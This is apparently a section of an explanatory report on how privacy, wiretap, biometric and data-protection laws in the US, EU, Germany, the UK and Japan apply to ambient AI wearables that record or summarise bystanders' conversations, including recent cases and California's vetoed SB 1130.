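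Some newer methods offer a mathematical guarantee that an altered voice reveals only a limited amount about the original. In *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) replace the vector representing a speaker's voice with one from a pool of other people, chosen partly at random to provide this guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover the words, which stay the same.

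Rewriting the words works better against this kind of recognition. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-Form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) had language models paraphrase telephone transcripts, and the matching program's performance fell to roughly chance. A model small enough to run locally did nearly as well as a large commercial one. The researchers did not test a program trained on paraphrased speech, and they note that paraphrasing can lose sarcasm or shades of meaning. Based on this evidence, Ana's summary probably hides Carla's manner of speaking much better than the transcript does. But it may still describe her landlord, her lease and her address, which are enough to identify her without any analysis of style.

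All these experiments compare two samples, so anyone trying to identify "Speaker B" would need other speech or writing by Carla. Ana's agent may have plenty from earlier conversations in which Ana used Carla's name. Searching a whole population is much harder, because at one false match in 30, comparing Carla's transcript with those of 10,000 people would produce more than 300 wrong matches. Removing names and voices therefore protects Carla fairly well from a stranger who finds one transcript, but poorly from a company or acquaintance that holds many.

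### Illinois and the written release

The strictest US voiceprint law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which also covers fingerprints and scans of the iris, retina, hand or face. Before collecting any of these, a private entity must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. The Act counts individuals as private entities, so it could apply to Ana as well as to the maker of her device.

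A person can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for actual losses if they are higher. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that plaintiffs need not show harm beyond the violation itself. That makes the Act unusually useful to bystanders, who can seldom prove that a recording harmed them.

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held that a company violated the Act every time an employee scanned a finger without proper consent. White Castle estimated that it could owe up to $17 billion in damages. In August 2024 the legislature amended the Act so that a person can recover damages only once for repeated collection by the same method. It also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a written release.

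The amendment greatly reduces the potential damages from ambient devices, which may analyze a voice every two seconds. If each two-second window had counted separately, a stranger who talked near Ana for an hour would have had 1,800 claims, worth $1.8 million at the lower rate. Under the amendment, the stranger has one claim, worth $1,000 at that rate.

Katelin Cruz, an Illinois resident, sued the notetaker company Fireflies.ai under the Act in December 2025 over an online meeting that an Illinois nonprofit had held the year before. She had no Fireflies account and had never accepted its terms. She alleges that the software analyzed her voice to tell her apart from other speakers, and so made a voiceprint without giving her written notice or getting her release. She also alleges that Fireflies had no public policy for destroying voiceprints. The surviving Illinois claim against Otter is basically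 the same.

### When is a vector a voiceprint?

Because the Act does not define "voiceprint", much depends on whether the vectors inside diarization software count as voiceprints. Recognizing only Ana doesn't avoid the question, because the filter has to turn a stranger's speech into a vector and compare it with Ana's to find out that the speech isn't hers.

The closest appeals court decision, *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), is about faces. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software turned the faces in photographs into strings of numbers and compared them with stored templates of users' faces. The trial judge thought the company could not reasonably be expected to get consent from non-users. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and said Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act protects non-users too. It still ruled for Meta because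 the evidence showed that the numbers could not be used to identify anyone.

That reasoning would help the maker of an owner-only filter, which uses a stranger's vector for an instant and then deletes it. It would help the maker of a memory product less. The systems that Vispute and colleagues tested keep vectors so that they can recognize the same person next week, and a court could easily regard recognition across meetings as identification, whether or not the system has the person's name. Even for the filter, a plaintiff could argue that the stranger's vector is the same kind of data as Ana's enrolled voiceprint and could be used to recognize the stranger if anyone saved it. Judges in Illinois also do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

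### Texas and Washington

The 2009 Texas law prohibits capturing a voiceprint for a commercial purpose unless the company informs the person and gets consent, which does not have to be in writing. Only the state attorney general can sue, but the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. Texas obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over facial recognition. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle several privacy claims, including one that it had collected voiceprints and face scans without consent.

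Since January 2026, the Texas law has exempted developing and offering AI systems, unless someone uses the system to uniquely identify a specific individual. There is a good argument that the exemption covers diarization that only labels "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", but not that it covers a list of people whom the device must recognize and leave out.

Washington's 2017 law requires a company to give notice, obtain consent or provide a way to prevent later commercial use before adding a biometric identifier to a database. The law's definition of biometric identifiers includes voiceprints but excludes audio recordings and "data generated therefrom". That exclusion could cover nearly every voiceprint, since software usually makes them from recorded sound. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

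The state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is probably more useful to a bystander. It treats biometric data, including voice recordings from which software could extract an identifying template, as health data. Businesses generally need consent to collect such data unless they need it to provide a service the consumer requested, and Carla requested none. She could sue under the state's consumer protection law, but she would have to show an injury to her business or property, which would be difficult after one conversation over coffee.

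### The refusal paradox

Suppose Carla tells Ana that she never wants the device to store her words. To honor that request next week, when Ana may have forgotten it, the device has to recognize Carla's voice, which requires keeping her voiceprint. So Carla, who asked for less collection, ends up in a biometric database, and in Illinois she would first have to sign a release.

Carla might accept a voiceprint without contradicting herself, because she objects to the storage of what she says and the device would use the voiceprint only to leave her out. But somebody would have to explain that to her, and she would have to trust the company with data she cannot change if it leaks. A refusal list also does not protect strangers, who never learn that there is something to refuse. European law raises much the same difficulty, because it gives special protection to biometric data used to identify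 people.

A temporary list would be less intrusive. The device could make a voiceprint from Carla's refusal, use it until she leaves and then delete it. But she would have to refuse again the next time they met for coffee, and a single short sentence makes a poor voiceprint. Ana could also switch the device off, which would exclude Carla completely without using biometrics. However, Ana would have to remember to do so, and she may have bought the device to help with a poor memory.

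Enrolling only the wearer reverses the default. Ana consents to giving her own voiceprint, and Carla is left out without doing anything. The drawbacks are the errors described above, the loss of half the conversation, and the vectors that the filter briefly makes from everyone else's voices. Apple gave up this protection when it decided not to train its watch on the wearer's voice.

A device might also pick out the wearer's speech without comparing voices. Smart glasses have several microphones at fixed distances from the wearer's mouth, so software can use differences between their signals to separate the wearer from people nearby. *Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition on Smart Glasses* (2025) describes such a system and a test with a bystander at 72 combinations of height, angle and distance. The system made 14.4% fewer word errors on average than a strong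 single-channel system. That result measures how well the glasses transcribe the wearer, but it doesn't show how many of a bystander's words they also transcribe.

A device could also sense the wearer's mouth moving. *Beyond the Voice* (2025) reports a median equal error rate below 1% among 43 people who wore motion sensors while speaking. Three people, all non-native English speakers, had much higher error rates, although language background alone did not explain the errors. The sensors sit around the mouth, which few people would tolerate in a café. The movement pattern is also a biometric, though it belongs to the wearer.

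Finally, a physical cover can stop the microphone from capturing a usable voiceprint. *Before the Mic* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3D-printed attachment that distorts sound between roughly 300 and 700 hertz, a range that carries much of what identifies a voice, and mostly spares the frequencies that carry words. Across eight microphones, it defeated more than 90% of attempts to match a voiceprint. It is meant for people who have to speak into a microphone they do not trust, but only Ana could attach it to her device. It would also stop the device from recognizing her by voice, so she could not combine it with owner-only capture.

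| Approach | Whose voiceprint the device keeps | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| List of people who refused | Everyone on the list | Everything the strangers say |
| Voiceprint for one conversation | Carla's, until she leaves | The strangers' speech, and Carla's next time unless she refuses again |
| Enroll only the wearer | Ana's | Some bystander speech, and anything Ana repeats |
| Microphone position or mouth movement | Nobody's | Probably some nearby speech, and anything Ana repeats |
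| Disguise the voice, or cover the microphone | Nobody's, if the disguise holds | All the words |

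## What do laws outside the United States require?

In the European Union, the law would cover Ana's agent whether it recorded a conversation or only summarized it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers the processing of personal data, meaning "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Individual countries add their own criminal laws. In Germany, it is an offense to record a private conversation without permission, even for someone taking part in it.

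### Any information about a person

Processing under the GDPR includes collecting, storing, altering, sharing and deleting data, so it begins when sound enters Ana's 15-second buffer. The German data protection association GDD (2026) makes the same point about meeting software, which has to hold sound briefly before transcribing it. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from a German technology industry association, separates recording, processing and storing, and argues that a sensor can be on without making a recording. That distinction helps in judging how intrusive a device is, but the GDPR still applies to the device.

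In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam were the trainee's personal data, because the term includes opinions as well as facts. By that standard, the café summary is personal data about everyone it identifies, and "Send Carla the lease by Friday" is about Carla as well as Ana.

A wrong inference also qualifies. If Dev's mother started chemotherapy and the agent recorded that Dev did, the note is still information about Dev's health, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. The Court said in a 2023 case against Meta that this stricter protection applies whether or not the information is correct.

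A note that two strangers discussed a holiday would not be personal data if nobody could reasonably work out who they were. But a first name and a workplace, together with the time and place of the conversation, will often be enough to identify someone.

### When private use is exempt

The GDPR does not apply to what a person does in a "purely personal or household activity". Two judgments under an earlier directive set the limits of this exemption.

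Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, made web pages at home about her church colleagues and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption for personal or household activities in data protection law did not cover her, because anyone on the internet could read the pages. It also held that the foot injury was health data.

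In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice decided that recording with a home security camera is not purely personal if the camera covers even part of a public space. František Ryneš had put a camera under the eaves of his house in the Czech Republic after attacks on his home. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite, in a loop that overwrote old footage. When somebody broke a window, police used the footage to identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the legality of the recording. The Court added that Ryneš might still have had a lawful reason for recording, such as protecting his family. It also said that keeping an address book is a household activity, even though it holds information about other people.

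Ana's task list resembles the address book. If she typed the news about Dev into her own calendar, hardly anyone would expect the GDPR to apply. Her microphone's recording of the next table is more like the footage from the camera under the eaves, which was also recorded on a loop.

Regulators and lawyers disagree about when personal use of wearable devices is exempt from EU data protection law. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), a non-binding text from the board of Europe's national data protection authorities, exempts a wearer who shares a photo only with a friend, or who uses the glasses for translation in a private setting. The board wants the exemption read narrowly and warns that microphones can record background conversations the wearer has no part in. Hamburg's authority is stricter, concluding that wearers of Meta's glasses may generally not record people outside their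 close family and friends, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026). By contrast, *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, by the German law firm Noerr, argues that the exemption permits purely private use of such cameras.

Noerr's reading fits how people treat holiday photos that include strangers. But an ambient agent may record all morning, far longer than it takes to snap a photo. The household exemption probably covers Ana's notes of her own conversation over coffee but not a transcript of the strangers. If she posts any of it publicly, the exemption doesn't apply, as in *Lindqvist*.

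An employer cannot use the exemption. If Ana were Carla's letting agent and the coffee were a work meeting, Ana's firm would be a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process data. An employee who secretly records colleagues to publish the recordings would also lose the exemption. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* relays an account of workers, some from labor unions, who used smart glasses to record internal meetings and posted the recordings on social media.

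Ana's exemption does not cover the vendor either. The EDPB points out that the GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for private processing. A company that analyzes what the glasses pick up in order to answer the wearer can be a controller, and it should not rely on the wearer to inform other people. That conflicts with the usual terms of service, which make the customer responsible for consent. A vendor has a better argument that it is not a controller if all the processing happens on Ana's phone and it receives none of the data.

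### Finding a legal basis

A controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. The vendor's contract with Ana can justify processing data about her, but it doesn't cover Carla, who has signed nothing. For bystanders like Carla, the vendor has to rely on consent or legitimate interests.

Consent has to be informed and given before the recording. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the European Data Protection Board's conclusion that consent obtained after the recording "would not be valid". Ana therefore couldn't get valid consent by showing Carla the summary and then asking whether she minded.

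Relying on legitimate interests requires a genuine interest, a need for the processing to serve it, and a balance that does not favor the person affected. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) reports the regulator's view that the balance will usually favor the bystander, because the glasses can record covertly. The regulator accepted that blind or partially sighted wearers might sometimes have the stronger interest. A wearer with a memory impairment could argue the same. But the regulator relied partly on the fact that a cane or a guide dog often makes a blind wearer recognizable, and Carla has no comparable sign that Ana forgets things.

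Training AI on the conversations is harder to justify. *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the board considers a legitimate interest in such training "particularly difficult to demonstrate". Hamburg went further and concluded that once training is switched on, the wearer loses the household exemption and becomes jointly responsible with Meta. A Cologne court had let Meta train on public Facebook and Instagram posts in 2025, but Hamburg reasoned that those users had accounts, warnings and a way to object, which people near a pair of glasses lack.

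The EU may soon loosen these rules. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) describes changes that EU member states backed in October. The changes would explicitly recognize legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. The member states also dropped an unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed. If the text becomes law, Carla would have to justify her objection, and the company could sometimes continue despite it.

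Employers have a little more leeway. The law firm Heuking (2026) reports the Bavarian authority's view that employees often cannot consent freely, so an employer should rely on legitimate interests instead and show that it needs the transcript. SKW Schwarz, another firm, thinks employers can rely on legitimate interests if participants know in advance and have a real alternative, but not for disciplinary hearings, job interviews or meetings about health. Brandi disagrees and treats consent as mandatory unless the company has an agreement with its works council.

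Information about Dev's chemotherapy creates the most serious problem for a vendor or an employer. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one. For a commercial memory service, the only realistic exception is Dev's explicit consent. Under European law, Dev may therefore have the strongest claim of anyone in the example, despite having no claim under US wiretap law.

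### Notice, access and erasure

The deadline for informing someone depends on where the data came from. A controller that collects data directly from a person must inform them at the time. In December 2025 the Court of Justice applied this rule to body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm. Euro Security's *European Court of Justice establishes clear rules for body cameras* treats the ruling as binding guidance for such cameras throughout Europe. By the same logic, a controller would have to inform Carla, the barista and the strangers as the microphone picks them up.

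Dev's information came from Dev's friends, so a different article of the GDPR applies. The controller must inform Dev within a month at most and say where the data came from. A company that complied would have to tell Dev that it holds a note about chemotherapy taken from a conversation in a café. This would embarrass Ana and might hurt Dev, but without the notice Dev has no way to object. In practice, the company rarely knows who Dev is or how to contact Dev. The GDPR waives the duty if informing someone is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the controller must then protect the person in other ways, such as publishing a general notice about its data processing.

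People can ask a controller for a copy of their data, have errors corrected, have data erased and object to its use. Correction is useful to someone misquoted in a summary, and interception laws don't offer it. But people can use these rights only if they know the data exists. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group noyb told Soares that a bystander who does find out has to walk up to the wearer and ask for deletion.

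A request to the company may not help Carla much. If the summaries are encrypted so that the company can't read them, she is protected from misuse, but the company also can't find the ones about her. Even the wearer's own deletion can be incomplete. Hamburg found that clearing the chat history in Meta's app left the same queries in a separate voice log. Withdrawing permission to store voice recordings did not remove the old ones.

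Carla could complain to a regulator without hiring a lawyer, and regulators can fine companies up to 4% of worldwide turnover. If she sued for compensation, she would have to show some harm, such as distress, and she could not claim a fixed sum like California's $5,000.

### When a voice becomes biometric data

A recording of Carla's voice is personal data. It becomes biometric data when software processes it in a way that can uniquely identify her or confirm her identity, and Article 9 applies if the purpose is to identify her. A voiceprint on a refusal list meets both conditions, so Carla would have to give explicit consent before the device could recognize her and leave her out.

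As in Illinois, the status of diarization is less clear, but keeping the vectors to match voices later makes it more likely to fall under Article 9 of the GDPR. GDD's June 2026 model rules for AI transcription include a section on avoiding "Article 9 traps" through technical design.

Enrolling only the wearer may not solve the consent problem. In its 2020 guidelines on video devices, the EDPB described a hotel that uses face recognition to spot VIP guests who have agreed to it. The board considered this unlawful unless every other guest agreed too, since the system has to scan everyone to find the VIPs. A filter that listens for Ana's voice scans the strangers' voices in much the same way. The household exemption might cover a filter that runs entirely on Ana's device, but an employer or a cloud service would have to address the hotel example.

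### What regulators advise

Some authorities have gone beyond explaining the law and now advise against the products. On November 19, 2026, after examining six models, the Dutch authority told consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now, according to Soares. It also urged venue owners to ban them through house rules, so a Dutch café could ban Ana's glasses regardless of how the GDPR applies to her. Dutch groups have asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expect a ruling by December 24.

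Other regulators give advice on etiquette as well as law. Poland's regulator, UODO, says in *Smart glasses pose privacy risks* (2026) that the GDPR applies to any use that is not purely personal. Its public leaflet, *Smart glasses*, advises wearers to tell people nearby, switch off the microphone and ask before sharing. France's regulator, the CNIL, says wearers must respect the privacy of anyone whose image or voice the glasses may capture, and obtain consent where necessary. In a CNIL survey of 2,128 adults in January 2026, 67% thought smart glasses put privacy at risk.

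Nearly all of this guidance concerns glasses, and most of it concerns cameras. The reasoning about microphones also applies to a pendant or a watch, but no European authority has set out in comparable detail what an audio-only device must do.

### Germany's law on the spoken word

Section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code protects non-public speech, and violations carry up to three years in prison or a fine. It has no one-party consent rule, so Ana needs Carla's permission as well as Ben's. If Carla knows about the device and keeps talking, a court may find that she agreed.

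Under German law, speech can be "non-public" even when the audience is large. The University of Duisburg-Essen (2025) tells its students that lectures are non-public, so recording one without consent is a crime. The law is less clear about conversations in a busy café. German courts have disagreed about speech in public places that bystanders can easily hear, particularly when people have recorded police officers. Quiet talk at a table is more likely to be protected than an argument at the counter.

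This section treats several acts separately. The last column shows how each one applies to a device that transcribes from a short buffer, deletes the audio and keeps only a summary.

| Act | What section 201 forbids | Summary-only device |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Capturing someone's non-public words on a sound medium | Depends on whether the buffer counts as a recording |
| Using | Using such a recording, or giving a third person access to it | Transcribing the buffer might count; sending Ben the summary after the sound has gone probably doesn't |
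| Listening | Hearing, with a listening device, non-public words not meant for the listener | Doesn't fit Carla's words to Ana; may fit the strangers' words |
| Publishing | Telling the public the words, or their gist, after illegal recording or listening | Covers posting the summary if that could harm someone's legitimate interests |

Carla's case depends mostly on whether briefly buffering sound counts as recording it. A maker would argue that the offense exists because a recording lets people replay words the speaker expected to vanish, and that nobody can replay sound a chip holds only for a moment. Schmidt, in *AI Transcription of Meetings*, thinks some technical configurations may allow transcription without participants' active consent. An opponent would argue that the statute sets no minimum duration. The MIT watch plainly made recordings, since it uploaded whole clips of speech.

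If the buffer does not count, Ana may keep a summary of what Carla said to her without committing this offense, because Carla meant Ana to hear it. The strangers did not mean Ana to hear them, so listening is then the more natural charge. But it is uncertain whether Ana "hears" them when software listens and she reads the result.

Ana's usual defense, that she never meant to record strangers, is also weaker in Germany than under the US Wiretap Act. German criminal law generally treats people as acting intentionally if they foresee a result as possible and accept it. Ana comes close to that if she keeps the microphone on after finding strangers' talk in her summaries. However, prosecutors normally act only if the person recorded files a complaint within three months of learning about the recording. German law also bans some concealed listening devices, whatever their owner records.

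### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the household exemption. The most useful UK case on sound is *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), in which a county court found that a man's doorbell and security cameras had breached his neighbor's data protection rights. The judge considered the audio more intrusive than the video because the microphones reached well beyond the area the owner had reason to protect. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but bystanders could make the same complaint about a device that picks up sound from farther away than its user's conversation requires.

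CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium of the G7 authorities' positions, summarizes guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office on connected consumer products. Under that guidance, recordings that a user publishes online generally fall outside the exemption for personal or household use. Companies must tell users if they will use recordings to improve AI, and they may not collect data just in case it proves useful. CMS's *Would you want to know if someone was recording you right now?* (2026), a law firm's note, treats as unsettled whether wearers are data controllers.

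Britain has no general equivalent of section 201. Its interception offense covers communications that a postal service or telecommunications system is carrying, so it doesn't apply to talk across a café table. Ana could secretly record Carla for her own use without committing a crime, although publishing the recording could lead to a civil claim for misuse of private information.

### Japan

The same compendium, published in June 2026, covers guidance from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission on cameras that identify faces and advertising displays that analyze them. The guidance does not address AI recorders, so it applies to ambient agents only by analogy. The Commission treats images as personal information if they can identify someone, and it expects more care when a system extracts facial features. Operators must state their purpose specifically enough for a person to predict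 how the operators will use the data.

Japan's statute extends this reasoning to sound, because it also counts voice features that can identify a speaker as personal information. A company must generally have a person's consent before it acquires their medical history, which would protect Dev. But these duties apply only to businesses, so they don't cover Ana's private use, and the strangers would have to rely on the maker's duties.

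## What have lawmakers tried to require of the devices themselves?

Lawmakers first banned devices made for spying and have more recently tried to require wearables to show when they are recording. The older bans are a poor fit for a watch or a pair of glasses that does many other things. In August 2026, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required recording indicators, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30.

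### Microphones in olives and cuff links

The federal Wiretap Act has restricted eavesdropping devices since 1968. Section 2512 of Title 18 makes it a crime to manufacture, sell, ship or possess a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, and the government can seize the device. The ban exempts communications companies and government agencies in the normal course of their work.

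Congress had spy gadgets in mind when it wrote 18 U.S.C. § 2512. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* lists examples from the 1968 Senate report, including a transmitter in a martini olive and microphones disguised as cuff links, staplers and wristwatches. The report exempted the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, which can also pick up distant conversations but have an ordinary use.

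Ana's smartwatch also tells the time, counts her steps and takes her calls, so a prosecutor could hardly show that its main use is secret listening. A pendant that only listens is a harder case. Its maker would say that people buy it to remember their own conversations, often with friends who know about it, and a visible light would support that claim. A prosecutor would have a stronger case against someone who sells glasses with the recording light disconnected, since the only effect of that change is to hide the recording.

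The section is stricter about advertising, banning any advertisement that promotes a device for secret interception, even an ordinary device. The U.S. Department of Justice, citing *United States v. Bast* (1974), says the ban applies even when one party's consent would make the interceptions lawful. A company could therefore sell a pendant lawfully but commit a crime by advertising it for secret interception. Granola's assurance that other people in the room won't know it is there comes fairly close to such advertising, although the company could answer that it was only promising not to disrupt the meeting.

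### The doll that German parents had to destroy

Germany's ban reaches further, and its regulator has used it against consumer products. In February 2017 the telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), banned My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected doll, as a concealed surveillance device. It was worried that toys with hidden microphones could transmit sound without anyone noticing. The regulator told parents to destroy the dolls, and toy stores across Europe withdrew them, according to EPIC's *German Agency Tells Parents to Destroy "My Friend Cayla" Dolls* (2017). EPIC and other groups had complained about the doll to the US Federal Trade Commission, which had not acted.

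The ban was then in section 90 of Germany's Telecommunications Act. It covered transmitting devices disguised as another object or hidden inside an everyday one, if they were intended for secret listening and especially suited to it. CMS's *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?* explains that the Act prohibited possessing such a device as well as making, importing or distributing it, so families could not keep the doll.

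Nine months later the Bundesnetzagentur banned the sale of certain smartwatches for children aged 5 to 12. An app let parents listen to the child's surroundings, and the regulator found that some parents had used it to eavesdrop on teachers during lessons.

These watches are the nearest precedent for Ana's, but they let someone elsewhere listen without anyone in the room knowing. Ana is at the table, and her watch does not let anyone else listen in. A pendant that looks like jewelry and sends speech to a server is closer to the doll. The pendant's maker would still argue that it is meant for remembering the wearer's own conversations, and the German ban, like the American one, depends heavily on a device's purpose. Neither ban deals well with an ambient agent, because it picks up the strangers' conversation as a side effect.

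### California's SB 1130

State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes tried to regulate wearables regardless of their purpose with SB 1130, which she introduced on February 17, 2026. Her office's announcement, *Reyes Proposes Clear Protections Against Secret Recordings Using Wearable Technology*, said the bill would require explicit consent before a wearable recorded anyone inside a place of business and would keep recording lights visible. But the bill itself required consent only in areas where people reasonably expect privacy. It banned disabling a recording light but did not require devices to have one.

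The table compares that version, as the Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 1130* (2026) describes it, with the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026).

| Subject | As introduced in February | As passed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Anything that "can be worn" and can record, or can transmit data it receives | Devices designed for wearing, not holding, that can record or can transmit sound or video; not ordinary headphones, work headsets or police body cameras |
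| Recording other people | Explicit consent in areas of a business where they reasonably expect privacy | The same |
| Recording indicator | Not required | Required on devices made or sold in the state from 2028 |
| Tools for disabling an indicator | A crime to make, sell, buy or use | A civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each knowing violation |
| Penalty for recording without consent | Misdemeanor or felony, with a fine of up to $2,500, or $10,000 for repeat offenders | Misdemeanor, with up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $1,500 |

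Lawmakers first changed SB 1130's definition of the devices it covers. TechNet, a technology industry association, had complained that people can attach almost anything to their bodies, including phones and tablets. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1130* (2026) records that in April Reyes agreed to replace "can be" worn with "is designed to be" worn. The committee noted that the bill did not then regulate the products' design and only tried to stop the trade in tools that hide the products' lights. By May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1130* (2026), the bill made recording without consent a misdemeanor.

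The indicator requirement came in June, when Reyes added it at the request of an Assembly committee. In *SB 1130* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also assumed that people recorded in violation of the bill could sue for $5,000 under California's existing privacy act. By the end of August, lawmakers had barred private suits over illegal recording, so a bystander who discovered a recording would have had to persuade a prosecutor to bring a case. The final text also said that makers and service providers were not liable for illegal recording merely because they supplied the device or ran the service.

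According to CalMatters' *SB 1130* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill 57 to 14 on August 30 after 58 seconds of discussion. The Senate agreed to the changes the next day, 29 to 10.

### The arguments for and against

Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing nonprofit, had asked in April for both the narrower definition and the mandatory indicator. It noted that someone recording with a phone usually has to hold it up and aim it, so other people can see it and object. Glasses remove that cue, and the group wanted the law to make manufacturers replace it. It cited a woman who realized during a bikini wax that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician said they were off, but the woman could not check. The state's existing ban on secret filming in places like changing rooms covers a "concealed" camera, and it is unclear whether a camera in plain sight on someone's face counts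 as concealed.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection offered a broader reason, borrowed from the law professor Daniel Solove. People who talk in public places know that others could hear them, but they rely on obscurity, meaning that nobody is paying attention or keeping notes. This describes strangers at the next table better than the usual question of whether they expected to be overheard. However, the bill's consent rule didn't protect obscurity, because it applied only where people had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Consumer Reports took that to mean places such as restrooms, locker rooms and medical examination rooms.

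CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, testified against the bill on July 1. It objected that the definition still covered headsets and action cameras and that it was unclear where a "reasonable expectation of privacy" began. It also said that a person who records illegally should be liable, not the device maker. TechNet gave the example of a patient who records a family card game in a doctor's waiting room and catches another patient in the background.

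The final text addressed several of these points by excluding headsets and protecting manufacturers. It did not resolve the uncertainty about private areas, which is a fair complaint about a criminal law. But California's existing consent law has the same weakness, since it also depends on what people in a given place can reasonably expect.

According to Sataua (2026), in *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*, Newsom agreed that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response." But he objected that the bill covered some smartwatches and other common devices, which could cause "significant confusion and unintended consequences." Austin (2026), in *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*, reports that he also vetoed the bill because California already bars people from recording others without consent in places generally considered private.

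That second reason is a good argument against the consent rule, but it does not answer the case for an indicator. Existing law forbids some recordings without requiring any sign that they are happening, and people cannot complain about recordings they don't know about. Newsom had used similar language in 2022, when he vetoed limits on what smart-speaker companies could do with voice recordings, citing the risk of unintended consequences and consumer confusion. When Sataua asked whether Newsom would support a narrower bill on wearables, his office said only that the veto message "speaks for itself."

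### A watch that keeps only summaries

The definition of a wearable recording device plainly covered an Apple Watch, because people wear it and it can record sound. But the consent rule applied only when the wearer used a device to "capture" sound, which the final text defined as collecting the sound and either storing it or transmitting it to another person. Capture did not include "temporary processing of sound or video that is not stored or transmitted" to someone else.

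Siri Recap appears to fit the exclusion. By Apple's account, the sound goes no further than Ana's own phone, which soon deletes it, and only text reaches Apple's servers, so no other person receives the sound. A prosecutor could argue that the watch and phone store the sound for a while, but if every moment of storage counted, the exclusion would cover almost nothing.

The answer changes if a device sends sound to its maker's servers, as the MIT research watch sent clips to the researchers' server. TechNet had pointed out that the Penal Code counts a business as a "person", so sending Carla's voice to a company would be transmitting it to another person, even if the company deleted it a second later. Two devices could then give their wearers identical summaries of the same conversation, but only the one that sent the sound to a company would have needed consent. The distinction makes some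 sense, since a company cannot leak or misuse a voice it never receives. But if Carla objects to the summary itself, it makes no difference to her where the software wrote it.

The indicator rule used the same definition of capture. From 2028, a watch sold in California would have needed a prominent signal for its voice memos, but Siri Recap could have kept listening without one. So Newsom was right that the bill covered smartwatches, but it would not have applied to the smartwatch feature that has worried people most.

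SB 1130 treated some wearers more generously than existing law does. Wiretap laws exempt hearing aids but not memory aids, whereas the bill exempted people with disabilities who use a device to support their "functional needs". Ana could have claimed this exemption if her poor memory amounted to a disability. Under the bill, a café could also have given its baristas headsets, but it would have had to tell customers if it intentionally recorded them.

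### Other bills and laws

By April 2026, at least ten states had considered bills on smart glasses that year, according to LexisNexis. Most of the bills, including Utah's HB 42, which became law, were about schools.

Louisiana's HB 410, the bill most relevant to Ana, requires someone who takes part in a private conversation to notify the others before recording it with a portable device. Sataua describes the enacted law as covering transcribing as well as recording, so deleting the audio does not avoid it. It is less clear whether the law covers a device that transcribes speech only to produce a summary. People who break the law can owe damages and legal fees.

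HB 410 requires notice but not consent, so Carla could not forbid the transcript, but she would know about it and could watch what she said or leave. Reporters' groups still thought it went too far, and the Louisiana Press Association warned that it could hinder newsgathering. The version the state House passed had many exceptions. One was for participants in their own homes, so Ana would not have had to tell Carla about the device in her kitchen, where Carla would expect the most privacy. Another was for people who record a conversation they take no part in. The strangers would therefore have had only the wiretap laws, which forbid such recordings more firmly but do nothing to reveal them.

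In October a committee of the Pennsylvania House approved a bill that would require visible recording indicators and ban using a nonuser's biometric data to identify that person. The ban is aimed at glasses that identify people by their faces. Depending on its wording, it could also stop a device from recognizing Carla's voice in order to leave her out.

In 2009, a bill in Congress called the Camera Phone Predator Alert Act would have required phones to make a sound when they took a picture. Congress did not pass it.

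| Measure | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Camera Phone Predator Alert Act | Phones make a sound when taking a picture | Not adopted |
| Utah HB 42 | Limits on smart glasses in schools | Enacted in 2026 |
| Louisiana HB 410 | Tell the other participants about recording or transcribing | Enacted in 2026 |
| California SB 1130 | Consent in private areas of businesses; recording indicators from 2028 | Vetoed on September 30, 2026 |
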